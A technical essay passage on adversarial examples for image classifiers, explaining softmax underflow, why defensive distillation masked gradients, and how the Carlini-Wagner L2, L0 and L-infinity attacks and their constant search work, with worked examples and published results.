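Cross-entropy goes wrong at leads much smaller than 600. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, trace the error to how standard software computes the softmax. To avoid overflow, the software subtracts the largest logit from all the others, so the largest exponential is exactly 1 and the rest are small amounts added to it. Near 1, 32-bit arithmetic rounds away additions smaller than about $10^{-7}$. Once the top class leads by more than about 16.6 logits, its computed probability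 is exactly 1, and the weight $1 - F_y$ is exactly zero. The weights on the other classes are small numbers that the program never adds to 1, so they remain positive up to a lead of about 88.

In their example, the logits are 9, −9 and −9, and the first class is correct. The exact loss is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, but the standard functions return zero for both the loss and the correct class's weight.

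For an untargeted attack, this creates an intermediate range, between leads of about 16.6 and 88, where the gradient still contains the terms that raise the wrong classes' logits but has lost the term that lowers the correct class's logit. A sign-based attack still takes full-size steps in this range, but in a distorted direction. At larger leads it has no gradient left. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, put the point where an exponential becomes zero at a lead of 103.28 in 32-bit arithmetic and 744.44 in 64-bit. The 32-bit figure is higher than 88 because the format can store extremely small numbers at reduced precision, though some hardware treats them as zero.

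These thresholds depend on the number format. The correct class's weight becomes zero at a lead of about 36.7 in 64-bit numbers and about 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. The small example above is therefore already past the threshold in bfloat16.

Barron and colleagues repair the fault by summing the small exponentials separately, without adding them to 1. The repaired loss gives an accurate weight for the correct class up to a lead of about 88. That would restore the direction of an untargeted sign-based attack in the intermediate range. The repair cannot enlarge the gradient, whose true value still shrinks exponentially with the lead, and it has no effect on a network whose leads run into the hundreds.

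### What distillation did to the gradients

Defensive distillation produces leads of that size. Papernot and colleagues had argued that training at a high temperature *T* would make a network less sensitive to its input. At temperature *T*, the derivative of a probability with respect to a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{F_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_k F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

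During training at temperature *T*, the network has to match its labels through $Z/T$, so it learns logits about *T* times larger. The gradients of the logits grow in proportion, which cancels the factor $1/T$ that would shrink the overall gradient if the logits were fixed. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the large logits remain and the softmax saturates.

Carlini and Wagner measured the growth by adding up the absolute values of an image's ten logits. This sum averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network (standard deviation 6.4) and 482 on a network distilled at *T* = 100 (standard deviation 457). Suppose the ten logits add up to zero and the nine wrong classes share one value. A sum of 5.8 then corresponds to a lead of 3.2 for the correct class, and a sum of 482 to a lead of 268. At a lead of 268, the softmax gives each wrong class a probability of about $10^{-116}$, which a 32-bit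 number stores as zero. The large standard deviation implies that some images have much smaller leads, so the gradient need not vanish for every image.

Papernot and McDaniel's fast gradient sign test had seemed to confirm the defence. It used an untargeted attack with epsilon = 0.3 on 10,000 test images, so it depended on the factor $1 - F_y$. When that factor is zero, the sign of the gradient is also zero, and the attack returns the image unchanged. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) observed this in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, where they distilled networks at *T* = 50 on MNIST, notMNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On MNIST and notMNIST, the fast gradient sign images for the distilled networks were usually identical to the originals. Images made against other networks fooled the distilled ones, so the apparent robustness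 came only from the missing gradient.

### A targeted sign attack also gets past distillation

If the algebra above is right, a targeted attack much simpler than Carlini and Wagner's should defeat defensive distillation. Ross and Doshi-Velez tried the targeted fast gradient sign method, with the next digit or class as the target. The gradients no longer vanished, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable as the others.

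Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, picked two MNIST digits at random, trained a network to tell them apart and distilled it at *T* = 30, which made its logits roughly 15 times larger. The untargeted fast gradient sign method and its iterative form mostly failed on the distilled network. The targeted versions of both succeeded, as did the Carlini-Wagner attack. Katzir and Elovici had expected the targeted and untargeted versions to perform the same, because with only two classes, an input that leaves one class must enter the other.

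With two classes, the untargeted gradient is $F_t(\nabla Z_y - \nabla Z_t)$ and the targeted gradient is $F_y(\nabla Z_y - \nabla Z_t)$. In exact arithmetic, their signs agree at every pixel, so the two attacks would produce the same image. Rounding therefore accounts for the whole difference between success and failure in this experiment, which makes it the cleanest test of the underflow explanation.

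Katzir and Elovici derive each class's weight as its probability minus its label, where the label is 1 for the class named in the loss and 0 for the others. As the temperature rises, the correct class's weight in an untargeted attack tends to 1 − 1 = 0, and the target's weight in a targeted attack tends to 0 − 1 = −1. They add that distillation typically increases the targeted gradient by several orders of magnitude, but that holds only where the ordinary network already gives the target most of the probability. On a confidently classified image, the target's weight is already near −1 before distillation, as in the table above, although distillation does increase the logit gradients that the weight multiplies.

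Their larger conclusion, that blocking targeted attacks would require a network that cannot learn, does not follow. They argue that training and attacks use the same loss gradient, but training uses the gradient with respect to the network's parameters and an attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels. A network can have small logit gradients with respect to the pixels and still respond strongly to changes in its parameters.

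Carlini and Wagner report one result that does not fit this pattern, and they could not explain it. The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after they divided the logits by *T*. This may be partly because a single targeted step is a weak attack. On their ordinary MNIST network, such a step reached a randomly chosen target only 42% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner report that L-BFGS, the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used to minimise targeted cross-entropy, failed on distilled networks because the gradient rounded to zero. This is puzzling because the gradient of the loss with respect to the target logit should then be −1. The most likely explanation is that the program computed the loss from probabilities it had already rounded. The paper's description supports this, since it refers to the gradient of the softmax output *F*, not of its logarithm. L-BFGS no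 longer failed when the logit margin was the objective.

### The 2016 remedy: divide the logits

Carlini and Wagner's earlier repair of JSMA was simpler than the margin. JSMA picks pixels by how strongly they affect the target class and all the other classes. One version uses the logits and another uses the probabilities, and distillation defeats each for a different reason.

The version that uses probabilities follows $\nabla F_t$, which contains the vanishing factor $F_t$. Katzir and Elovici attribute its failure to the part of the attack that tries to lower the correct class, which they regard as effectively an untargeted attack. This explanation is incomplete, because the part that raises the target's probability also has a vanishing gradient.

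The version of JSMA that uses logits has no vanishing gradient, but it weights all logits equally. Raising the target's logit from 10 to 20 is very useful, and raising another class's logit from −40 to −20 is harmless, but JSMA may reject a pixel that does both because it adds up the changes in all the other logits. Distillation enlarges the irrelevant changes along with the relevant ones. The logit margin avoids this problem because it uses only the target's logit and the largest of the others.

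In their 2016 note, Carlini and Wagner kept the probabilities but computed them from the logits divided by the distillation temperature:

$$\hat{F}(x) = \text{softmax}(Z(x)/T)$$

With *T* = 100, logits of 1000, 400 and 100 become 10, 4 and 1 again, and the target's probability returns from zero to 0.25%. They also scored each pixel by a difference in place of JSMA's product, and they changed one pixel at a time where JSMA had searched over pairs, which made the search 768 times cheaper. At each step, the attack changes the pixel *p* with the largest value of

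$$2\,\frac{\partial \hat{F}(x)_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat{F}(x)_j}{\partial x_p}$$

The sum in this rule is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1 for every image, so the rule chooses the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

This modified attack reached the target on 96.4% of MNIST images at *T* = 100. It also worked at the other temperatures Carlini and Wagner tested, from 1 to 100. Dividing the logits doesn't change any label, so the adversarial examples must have existed before the attack was modified.

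The modified attack works even though its gradient still contains the small factor $F_t$, because it only has to rank the pixels of one image against each other. A factor common to all pixels does not change the ranking. The attack therefore only needs a nonzero gradient, which dividing by *T* provides, whereas the search for the closest adversarial example requires more than a nonzero gradient.

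### Does the argument about *c* apply to cross-entropy?

Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results of some objectives to changes in the size of the gradient along the path from the original image to the adversarial one. The constant *c* stays fixed during a run, so it balances the objective against distance only if the objective's gradient stays roughly the same size. To check this, they moved in a straight line between original images and their adversarial examples, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. The target's logit changed almost linearly along the line, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is almost flat at the start and steep near the border between the classes.

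To start making progress against the distance term, the attack needs *c* to exceed the inverse of the gradient at the original image. Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large at the end, and gradient descent moves quickly towards the target class with almost no influence from the distance term. For $f_4$, which is one half minus the target's probability, the attack needed an average constant of $10^6$.

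A one-dimensional example with two classes reproduces these figures. Suppose that the correct class leads by 14 logits and that the lead falls by 1 for each unit of distance *d*, so the border is at *d* = 14. With squared distance, the outward pull of the objective must exceed 2*d* at every point before the border. The required constants are:

- For the logit margin, the gradient is 1 everywhere, and *c* = 28 is enough.
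- For targeted cross-entropy, the gradient falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the border, and *c* has to reach 56.
- For the target's probability, the gradient is about $e^{-14}$, or roughly $2^{-20}$, at the start and 0.25 at the border. The hardest point to pass is *d* = 1, where *c* has to be about 885,000, although 112 would be enough at the border.

The vanishing-gradient argument is convincing for objectives built on probabilities, and it explains the constant of about a million. Carlini and Wagner also apply it to cross-entropy. They say its gradient behaves like the target's probability. This is a mistake for targeted cross-entropy, because the logarithm cancels the small factor and the gradient changes by a factor of 2 over the whole path. Their own comparison of objectives supports this, since cross-entropy always succeeded and the probability-based functions often failed.

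Carlini and Wagner nevertheless attribute the measured values of $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-1}$ to $f_1$, the cross-entropy objective. Untargeted cross-entropy would produce both values if the logit gradients have a size of about 1, because its factor $1 - F_y$ is about $2^{-20}$ when the logit of class $y$ leads by 14 and exactly one half at the decision boundary. The measurement may come from an untargeted version of the experiment, as the reversed sign in the printed $f_1$ seems to.

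In the targeted search, the margin loss keeps only a modest advantage over cross-entropy. Its gradient does not weaken as the input approaches the decision boundary, and the loss, unlike cross-entropy, is cut off at zero.

### Counter-evidence on ImageNet

Targeted cross-entropy can be the faster objective. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, divide a targeted attack into three phases by the network's confidence and derive the gradient of cross-entropy in each. While another class has at least 90% of the probability, the gradient is approximately that class's logit gradient minus the target's. While no class reaches 90%, the gradient is a weighted sum of such differences, with weights that add up to less than 1. When the target has at least 90%, the gradient approaches zero. The formula for targeted cross-entropy goes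 through these phases as $F_t$ rises from 0 to 1.

They then attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and counted the iterations until the label first changed to the target. In one experiment they multiplied every gradient by the same constant, 0.0005. In the other they rescaled each step so that the absolute changes to all pixels added up to the same total. The means were:

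| Gradient followed | Same multiplier | Same perturbation per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Target's logit alone | 134 | 80 |
| Logit margin, kappa = 20 | 126 | 95 |

With equal perturbation per step, cross-entropy needed 55 iterations on average and the margin 95. The standard deviations were 28 and 52, so the standard errors over 1,000 images are below 2, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. Cross-entropy also changed the label with the smallest total $L_2$ perturbation of the four. It was faster in computing time too, since 250 iterations took 5.6 seconds with cross-entropy and 5.8 with the margin.

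The other column does not separate speed from step size. The sign method is the fastest there because taking the sign enlarges the steps, but it is the slowest when all steps are the same size.

Ozbulak and colleagues say cross-entropy is fast because it lowers the current class's logit while raising the target's. This distinguishes cross-entropy from the target's logit alone but not from the margin, which does the same, and it doesn't explain why the target's logit alone was faster than the margin. When one class dominates, the gradients of cross-entropy and the margin point in nearly the same direction, so the difference in speed presumably arises in the middle phase, where cross-entropy lowers several competing logits at once. The margin's implementation may also contribute, since it weighted the two logit gradients separately to reach a lead of 20.

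The experiment is strong evidence that targeted cross-entropy has a useful gradient from the start on an ordinary network. It is weaker evidence about the full Carlini-Wagner attack, because it left out the distance term and the search over *c*. The rescaled steps also hide any change in the gradient's size, which is what the argument about *c* concerns.

In the last phase of both experiments, the target's logit stopped rising under cross-entropy, while the logit-based objectives kept pushing it higher. When the target's logit leads a single rival by 20, cross-entropy's gradient has a weight of $e^{-20}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Ozbulak and colleagues report that in single precision the gradient is effectively zero below about $10^{-8}$, and taking the sign of a zero gradient does not help. An attacker who wants a confident misclassification therefore has good reason to use the margin.

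### When the advantage is real

Yu and colleagues' analysis of rounding errors supports the same division. They treat targeted and untargeted attacks separately, before and after success. When an untargeted attack has not yet succeeded, or a targeted attack has, enlarging the logits beyond a certain scale increases the relative error in the gradient. In the other two cases, larger logits reduce the error until some of the exponentials round to zero.

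Large logits also occur in networks trained without distillation. Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, using 1,000 test images and 100 iterations of PGD with untargeted cross-entropy at an $L_\infty$ epsilon of 0.031. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 left every prediction unchanged, but made the attack's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

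Yu and colleagues attacked the same network, which had a clean accuracy of 81.30%, with 100 iterations of untargeted PGD. Its robust accuracy was 79.12% under cross-entropy and 40.07% under the logit margin, so an evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have overestimated the defence's robustness almost twofold. On the other 29 networks they tested, however, robust accuracy under the two losses never differed by more than 2.7 percentage points, and cross-entropy was the stronger attack on 12.

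Avoiding vanishing gradients therefore gives the logit margin a large advantage, but only in uncommon cases. These are untargeted attacks on a network whose correct class leads by more than about 17 logits in 32-bit arithmetic, targeted attacks that must give the target a lead of that size, and any comparison with an objective built on the raw probabilities. A targeted search that stops at the border between the classes has no such advantage, provided the program computes cross-entropy from the logits. An evaluator can test for vanishing gradients by counting the zeros in the gradient, or by dividing the logits by a constant and rerunning the attack. If the measured robustness drops after the division, the earlier gradient was at fault.

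The margin's gradient also depends on scale. Its weights stay at 1 and −1, but the logit gradients grow and shrink with the logits. Multiplying all logits by 100 makes the margin's gradient 100 times larger, so the attack needs a *c* about 100 times smaller, which a search over *c* can find. Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle mask the margin's gradient too. Carlini and Wagner's $L_0$ attack stops when *c* exceeds $10^{10}$. On their MNIST network, a *c* between 0.1 and 1 was typically enough for the $L_2$ attack. If a defender divided the logits of such a network by $10^{12}$, the required *c* would rise to at least $10^{11}$, and the $L_0$ attack would report failure even though the network's predicted labels had not changed.

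## Running the attack step by step

The $L_2$ attack of Carlini and Wagner has six steps:

1. Pick the target class *t*.
2. Write each pixel as a function of a free variable *w*, chosen so that the pixel always lies between 0 and 1.
3. Fix a constant *c*, and let Adam minimise the squared distance plus *c* times the objective *f*.
4. Repeat the minimisation with other values of *c* to find the smallest one that succeeds.
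5. Start again from random points near the original image, and keep the closest adversarial example.
6. Round the pixels to whole values, and repair the image if rounding has changed its label back.

With the new variable, the quantity that Adam minimises is

$$\left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right)$$

where *f* is the logit margin, cut off at minus kappa.

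### The target and the network

Targeting a random wrong class gives a typical distance. Attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result gives the most accurate estimate of the untargeted distance, but it takes nine attacks per image on MNIST and 999 on ImageNet, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 target classes per ImageNet image. An image the network already misclassifies has an untargeted distance of zero, so a fifth of the distances for a classifier with 80% accuracy are zero unless the evaluator leaves those images out.

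The network must return logits. Carlini (2016), in *nn robust attacks*, the code published with the attack, asks the user for a prediction function without the softmax. If the softmax stays in, the attack silently minimises a difference of probabilities, the objective that failed on more than half of the average-case MNIST instances. The $L_0$ program, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), checks for this mistake and stops with an error if the outputs all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

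### Keeping the pixels valid

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel stays valid whatever value the optimiser gives $w_i$. The attack can therefore use any optimiser, including those that cannot handle limits on their variables.

Carlini and Wagner rejected clipping and projection, the two simpler methods in their MNIST comparison. Under clipping, if a pixel's variable has reached 1.3, the network still receives 1, so a small change to the variable doesn't affect the logits. The gradient of *f* for that pixel is therefore zero, even if a darker pixel would now be better. If the program also measures distance on the clipped image, the gradient of the distance term is zero too, and nothing moves the variable back.

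Projection moves out-of-range pixels back to the edge of the range after each step. This causes trouble with optimisers such as Adam, whose updates depend on earlier gradients. After pushing a pixel towards white for many steps, Adam keeps pushing it against the limit for a while even after the gradient reverses, because projection doesn't change its running average of past gradients.

Carlini and Wagner's MNIST results support avoiding clipping, but with the logit margin as the objective, projection did slightly better in the average case than the change of variables they adopted. The minimum-perturbation attack in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) uses projection to keep pixels in range.

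To start from the original image, the program has to solve the change of variables for *w*, which gives $w_i = \text{arctanh}(2x_i - 1)$. This is infinite for a pure black or pure white pixel. The $L_2$ program by Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, avoids the problem by first shrinking the pixel range by a factor of 0.9999995, which puts a black pixel at *w* = −7.6. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a software library for testing classifiers, describes the same method, with a division by the factor at the end to return unchanged pixels to their original values.

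At *w* = −7.6 the tanh curve is almost flat, so a small change in *w* changes the pixel by only about 0.0000005 times as much. Plain gradient descent would barely move such a pixel. Adam works better because it divides each variable's step by the typical size of that variable's recent gradients, but it moves a variable by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At the program's learning rate of 0.01, a black pixel takes about 650 steps to reach 10% grey, where *w* is −1.1. Most pixels of an MNIST digit are black, which is one reason short runs need a higher learning rate.

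### Minimising with Adam

Carlini and Wagner tried ordinary gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam. All three found solutions of the same quality, but Adam found them much faster. For each value of *c*, the program resets Adam's internal state and runs up to 10,000 iterations.

The program checks the label after every iteration and stores the closest successful image from any iteration and any *c*, because the last image may be on the wrong side of the border between two classes. Near that border, the distance term pulls the image back toward the original whenever *f* is zero, and *f* pushes it across again once the label is lost.

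When kappa is above zero, the program subtracts it from the target's logit before checking which logit is largest. An image that the network assigns to the target class therefore counts as a failure if the target's logit leads the next largest by less than kappa.

### A worked example

Take an image whose logit margin starts at 2 and falls by 4 for each unit of distance *d*. With kappa = 0, the attack minimises

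$$d^2 + c \cdot \max(2 - 4d,\ 0)$$

The margin reaches zero at *d* = 0.5, the distance of the closest adversarial example. Before that point, the first term rises at a rate of 2*d* and the second falls at a rate of 4*c*, so the rates balance at *d* = 2*c*. If *c* is below 0.25, the attack stops at this balance point, short of the border. If *c* is 0.25 or more, the minimum is at *d* = 0.5.

The program doesn't know this threshold and has to search for it. It starts at *c* = 0.001 and multiplies *c* by 10 after each failure. After the first success, it tries the midpoint between the largest *c* that failed and the smallest that worked. By default it makes nine runs, which on this image go as follows, if a tie counts as a success:

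| Run | *c* | Distance reached | Margin left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.992 | fails |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.92 | fails |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | fails |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | succeeds |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 | succeeds |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.5 | 0 | succeeds |
| 7 | 0.2125 | 0.425 | 0.3 | fails |
| 8 | 0.26875 | 0.5 | 0 | succeeds |
| 9 | 0.240625 | 0.48125 | 0.075 | fails |

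The search has narrowed the threshold to between 0.241 and 0.269.

With kappa set to 1, the second term becomes $c \cdot \max(2 - 4d, -1)$, which keeps falling until the target leads by 1, at *d* = 0.75. The two rates balance there when *c* = 0.375. A run with *c* = 0.3 stops at *d* = 0.6, where the network already outputs the target class, but the program rejects the result because the lead is only 0.4. In this example, the distance needed for a lead of kappa is (2 + kappa)/4, so each extra logit of lead adds 0.25. A kappa of 10 would put the adversarial example at *d* = 3, six times as far away as the closest one.

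The threshold for *c* follows a simple rule. If the margin starts at *g* and falls by *s* per unit of distance, the border is at *g*/*s* and the smallest working constant is

$$c^* = \frac{2g}{s^2}$$

Halving the slope at the same starting margin doubles the distance but quadruples *c*.

### How much the choice of c matters

In the worked example, every *c* above the threshold gives the same answer, but on a real network a large *c* gives worse answers. Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with values of *c* evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but the adversarial examples were farther from the original images.

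The difference arises because a real image can move in many directions. The distance term has zero gradient at the original image, so the first step follows the gradient of *f* for any *c*. With a large *c*, the search keeps following the path that lowers the margin fastest until it crosses the border. When *c* is small, the distance term bends the path towards a closer crossing.

For this reason Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest *c* that works. They compared the distance it gave with the distance from the best *c* for the same image. The smallest working *c* came within 5% of the best distance 70% of the time and within 30% of it 98% of the time. In almost a third of cases, some larger *c* gave a result at least 5% closer, so it makes sense to keep the closest image from all runs, as the program does. The comparison covers only the choice of *c*, and gradient descent may reach a local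 minimum even with the best *c*.

No single value of *c* suits a whole test set. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, recorded the best *c* that the nine-run search found for each MNIST image, and the values ranged from $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to $2^5$ (32). Adversarially trained networks often required a higher *c*. This follows from the rule above if such training makes the margin fall more slowly with distance.

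With the default settings, the program searches large values of *c* only coarsely. If an image needs *c* = 20, the program uses six of its nine runs to get from 0.001 to 100, then tries 55, 32.5 and 21.25 in the other three. An evaluator who attacks a hardened network should raise the number of runs or the starting value. Carlini notes in the program's comments that the starting value hardly matters when there are many runs.

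The search over *c* accounts for most of the attack's computation. Nine runs of 10,000 iterations require 90,000 gradient computations per image, although stopping early when progress stalls reduces the number. With early stopping, Rony and colleagues needed 54,007 gradient computations on average in an untargeted attack on MNIST, and attacking 1,000 images took 857 seconds on one GPU. The same attack on 1,000 ImageNet images took over 35 hours.

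*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing *c* to save time. Rony and colleagues tested this with 100 iterations, after a grid search for the best learning rate and *c* on each dataset. Against the hardest target class for each MNIST image, the attack succeeded 31.7% of the time with a single fixed *c*. Splitting the same 100 iterations evenly across four values of *c* raised the success rate to 69.9%, but the adversarial examples were at a mean distance of 5.01 from the original images. The full search succeeded every time, with a mean distance of 2.54.

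*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* instead adjusts the weight on the misclassification term during a single run, raising it while the network still gives the correct label and lowering it afterwards. Updating the weight at every iteration made it jump to very high values, so Rony and colleagues used a moving average of the weight instead. On one MNIST image, this reduced the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

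### Random starting points

Carlini and Wagner deal with local minima by running gradient descent from several random points and keeping the best result. They draw each point uniformly from a ball centered on the original image, with radius *r* equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In 784 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so more than 99.9% of these points are farther than 0.99*r* from the image. Each new search therefore starts about as far from the image as the best known adversarial example, in a random direction.

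The original paper describes random restarts, although Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) write in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* that it did not use them. The $L_2$ program starts every run at the original image, so an evaluator who downloads it has to add other starting points.

Random pixel noise is a poor way to choose the extra starting points, because a network often gives them all almost the same logits. For each point, Tashiro and colleagues instead draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each logit and take two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum, which pushes the logits in a different direction each time. On a hardened CIFAR-10 network, the logits of points chosen this way were on average 6.41 apart, compared with 0.38 for random noise.

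They then ran an untargeted $L_2$ attack from ten starting points per image on three adversarially trained networks. The mean distances were:

| Network | Random noise | Starts spread out in the logits |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.27 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | 1.58 | 1.32 |

On ImageNet, the better starting points reduced the distance by 16%, so even ten noisy restarts had overestimated that network's robustness. Both columns use ten restarts, so the experiment doesn't show how much ten restarts gain over one. In the MNIST comparison with exact minima, restarts from nearby random points had not helped much.

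The attacker also has to choose a radius for the random starts. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) uses a different search method but also restarts at random, sampling its starting points at half the distance of the best example so far. These starts leave the search room to approach the border from inside.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

The attack treats pixels as real numbers, but an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem first and then round each pixel to the nearest whole number. They write that rounding slightly degrades the adversarial example. If rounding restores the original label, they run a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, keeping every value whole, until the attack works again. This search never failed for them, and all their reported success rates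 are for the whole-number images.

The effect of rounding depends on image size. A perturbation with an $L_2$ distance of 1, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, changes each pixel by about 9 grey levels, and rounding hardly matters. The same distance spread evenly over the 268,203 values of a 299-by-299 colour image changes each value by only 0.49 levels, so rounding would return every value to its original. Real perturbations are uneven, so some of the change survives.

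Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran the published $L_2$ program at its default settings on 100 ImageNet images. When they converted the resulting pixel values to whole numbers, the success rate fell from 100% to 10%. This does not contradict Carlini and Wagner, because the program returns real-valued images and contains no repair step. But anyone who saves its output as ordinary image files will lose most of the adversarial examples on large images.

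Kappa = 0 makes the problem worse because it leaves the image right at the border. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that rounding sometimes moves such an image back into its true class, and that the Carlini-Wagner attack failed in tests with rounding but not in the same tests without it. In the worked example, any loss of distance at *d* = 0.5 restores the original label. With kappa = 1, the image lies at *d* = 0.75, and rounding would have to undo a third of the perturbation to restore the label. The distance is then 50% larger than necessary, so a higher kappa suits an attacker who needs a working file better than an evaluator who wants the minimum distance.

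Two other remedies add less distance. Rony and colleagues round the image in every iteration of their own attack, so each candidate they test is already a valid image. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to round each pixel up or down to a whole number, whichever helps the attack, instead of rounding to the nearest one.

### The L0 attack

A count of changed pixels has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the $L_2$ attack to discover which pixels the perturbation can do without:

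1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the $L_2$ attack on the allowed pixels only.
3. If it succeeds, estimate how much each pixel contributed to lowering *f*. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value and return to step 2.
4. If it fails, return the last successful image.

The contribution of pixel *i* is its change $\delta_i$ multiplied by $g_i$, the slope of *f* with respect to that pixel. The simpler ranking, by the size of the change alone, led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels. The paper's rule is to freeze the pixel with the smallest $g_i \cdot \delta_i$. Taken literally, this freezes the most useful pixel, because a helpful change lowers *f* and so makes the product negative. Carlini's program instead multiplies the absolute values and freezes the pixels with the smallest results.

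In a three-pixel example of the $L_0$ attack, the margin starts at 2 and falls by 4, 2 and 1 per unit of change in the first, second and third pixel. The $L_2$ attack, run as the first step, changes each pixel in proportion to its slope, by 0.381, 0.190 and 0.095. These changes lower the margin by 1.52, 0.38 and 0.10, so the $L_0$ attack freezes the third pixel, which lowers it least. The next $L_2$ run changes the remaining two pixels by 0.4 and 0.2, and the $L_0$ attack freezes the second pixel for the same reason. The first pixel alone can still bring the margin to zero with a change of 0.5. The attack fails if that pixel is frozen too, so the final perturbation changes one pixel.

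The method never unfreezes a pixel, so it can miss a smaller set of pixels to change. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds to the set.

The program takes several shortcuts:

- Each round starts from the previous round's solution, which usually needs only small corrections.
- Within a round, *c* starts low and doubles until the attack succeeds, and the next round keeps the same *c*. The paper suggests starting at $10^{-4}$ and giving up at $10^{10}$, while the program starts at 0.001 and gives up at 2 million.
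- A run stops at the first image in which the target leads by about 0.01 logits, without looking for a closer one.
- A round can freeze several pixels at once, up to nine when all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have changed. Once eleven or fewer changed pixels remain, it freezes one at a time.
- In a colour image, the program freezes the red, green and blue values of a pixel together.

With these shortcuts, the attack takes about as long on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as an $L_2$ attack with one starting point, but it is much slower on ImageNet.

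### The L-infinity attack

Carlini and Wagner first put the $L_\infty$ distance directly into the objective, as $c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_\infty$, and got very poor results. The penalty acts only on the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The penalty pulls the first back, perhaps to 0.48, but the gradient of *f* can push the second up to 0.51. On the next step the two pixels swap roles, and gradient descent can alternate between them indefinitely without reducing the maximum.

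Their solution is to penalise every change above a threshold $\tau$ at the same time:

$$\text{minimise } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i (|\delta_i| - \tau)^+$$

The printed formula omits the absolute value, but without it a pixel could become darker by any amount without penalty. The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1, which allows any change. If every change in the solution is below $\tau$, the attack multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and runs again from that solution. Otherwise it stops. As in the $L_0$ attack, *c* starts very low and doubles until the run succeeds.

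On the image with three pixels, the smallest maximum change that succeeds is 2/7, or about 0.286, with all three pixels changed equally. The attack still succeeds at $\tau$ = 0.314 and fails at the next threshold, 0.282. Its answer can be anywhere between 0.286 and 0.314, because reducing a change further below the threshold doesn't lower the objective. The factor of 0.9 thus allows an error of about 10%. A factor closer to 1 would reduce the error but require more rounds.

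The ideal solutions for the three distances on this image differ considerably:

| Distance minimised | Changes to the three pixels | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $L_2$ | 0.381, 0.190, 0.095 | 3 | 0.436 | 0.381 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.286, 0.286, 0.286 | 3 | 0.495 | 0.286 |

Carlini and Wagner report that their $L_\infty$ attack takes about as long as their $L_2$ attack with one starting point when each round starts from the previous solution. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) allowed 2,000 iterations for each combination of image, *c* and $\tau$, and tested only 100 images because the attack needed so much computation. Lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.16 by a factor of 0.9 per round takes 18 rounds, or 36,000 iterations per image even if the first *c* always works. The port in *attack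 cw* also multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9, but by default it tries five values of *c* with at most 1,000 iterations.

The *Cascade* experiments also set Adam's learning rate to 0.01/*c*, which was critical for finding adversarial examples at all. Adam adjusts its steps to the size of the gradient, so this rule makes the steps smaller as *c* grows. An evaluator whose $L_\infty$ attack fails on many images should try other learning rates before concluding that the network is robust.

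## What the 2017 tests showed

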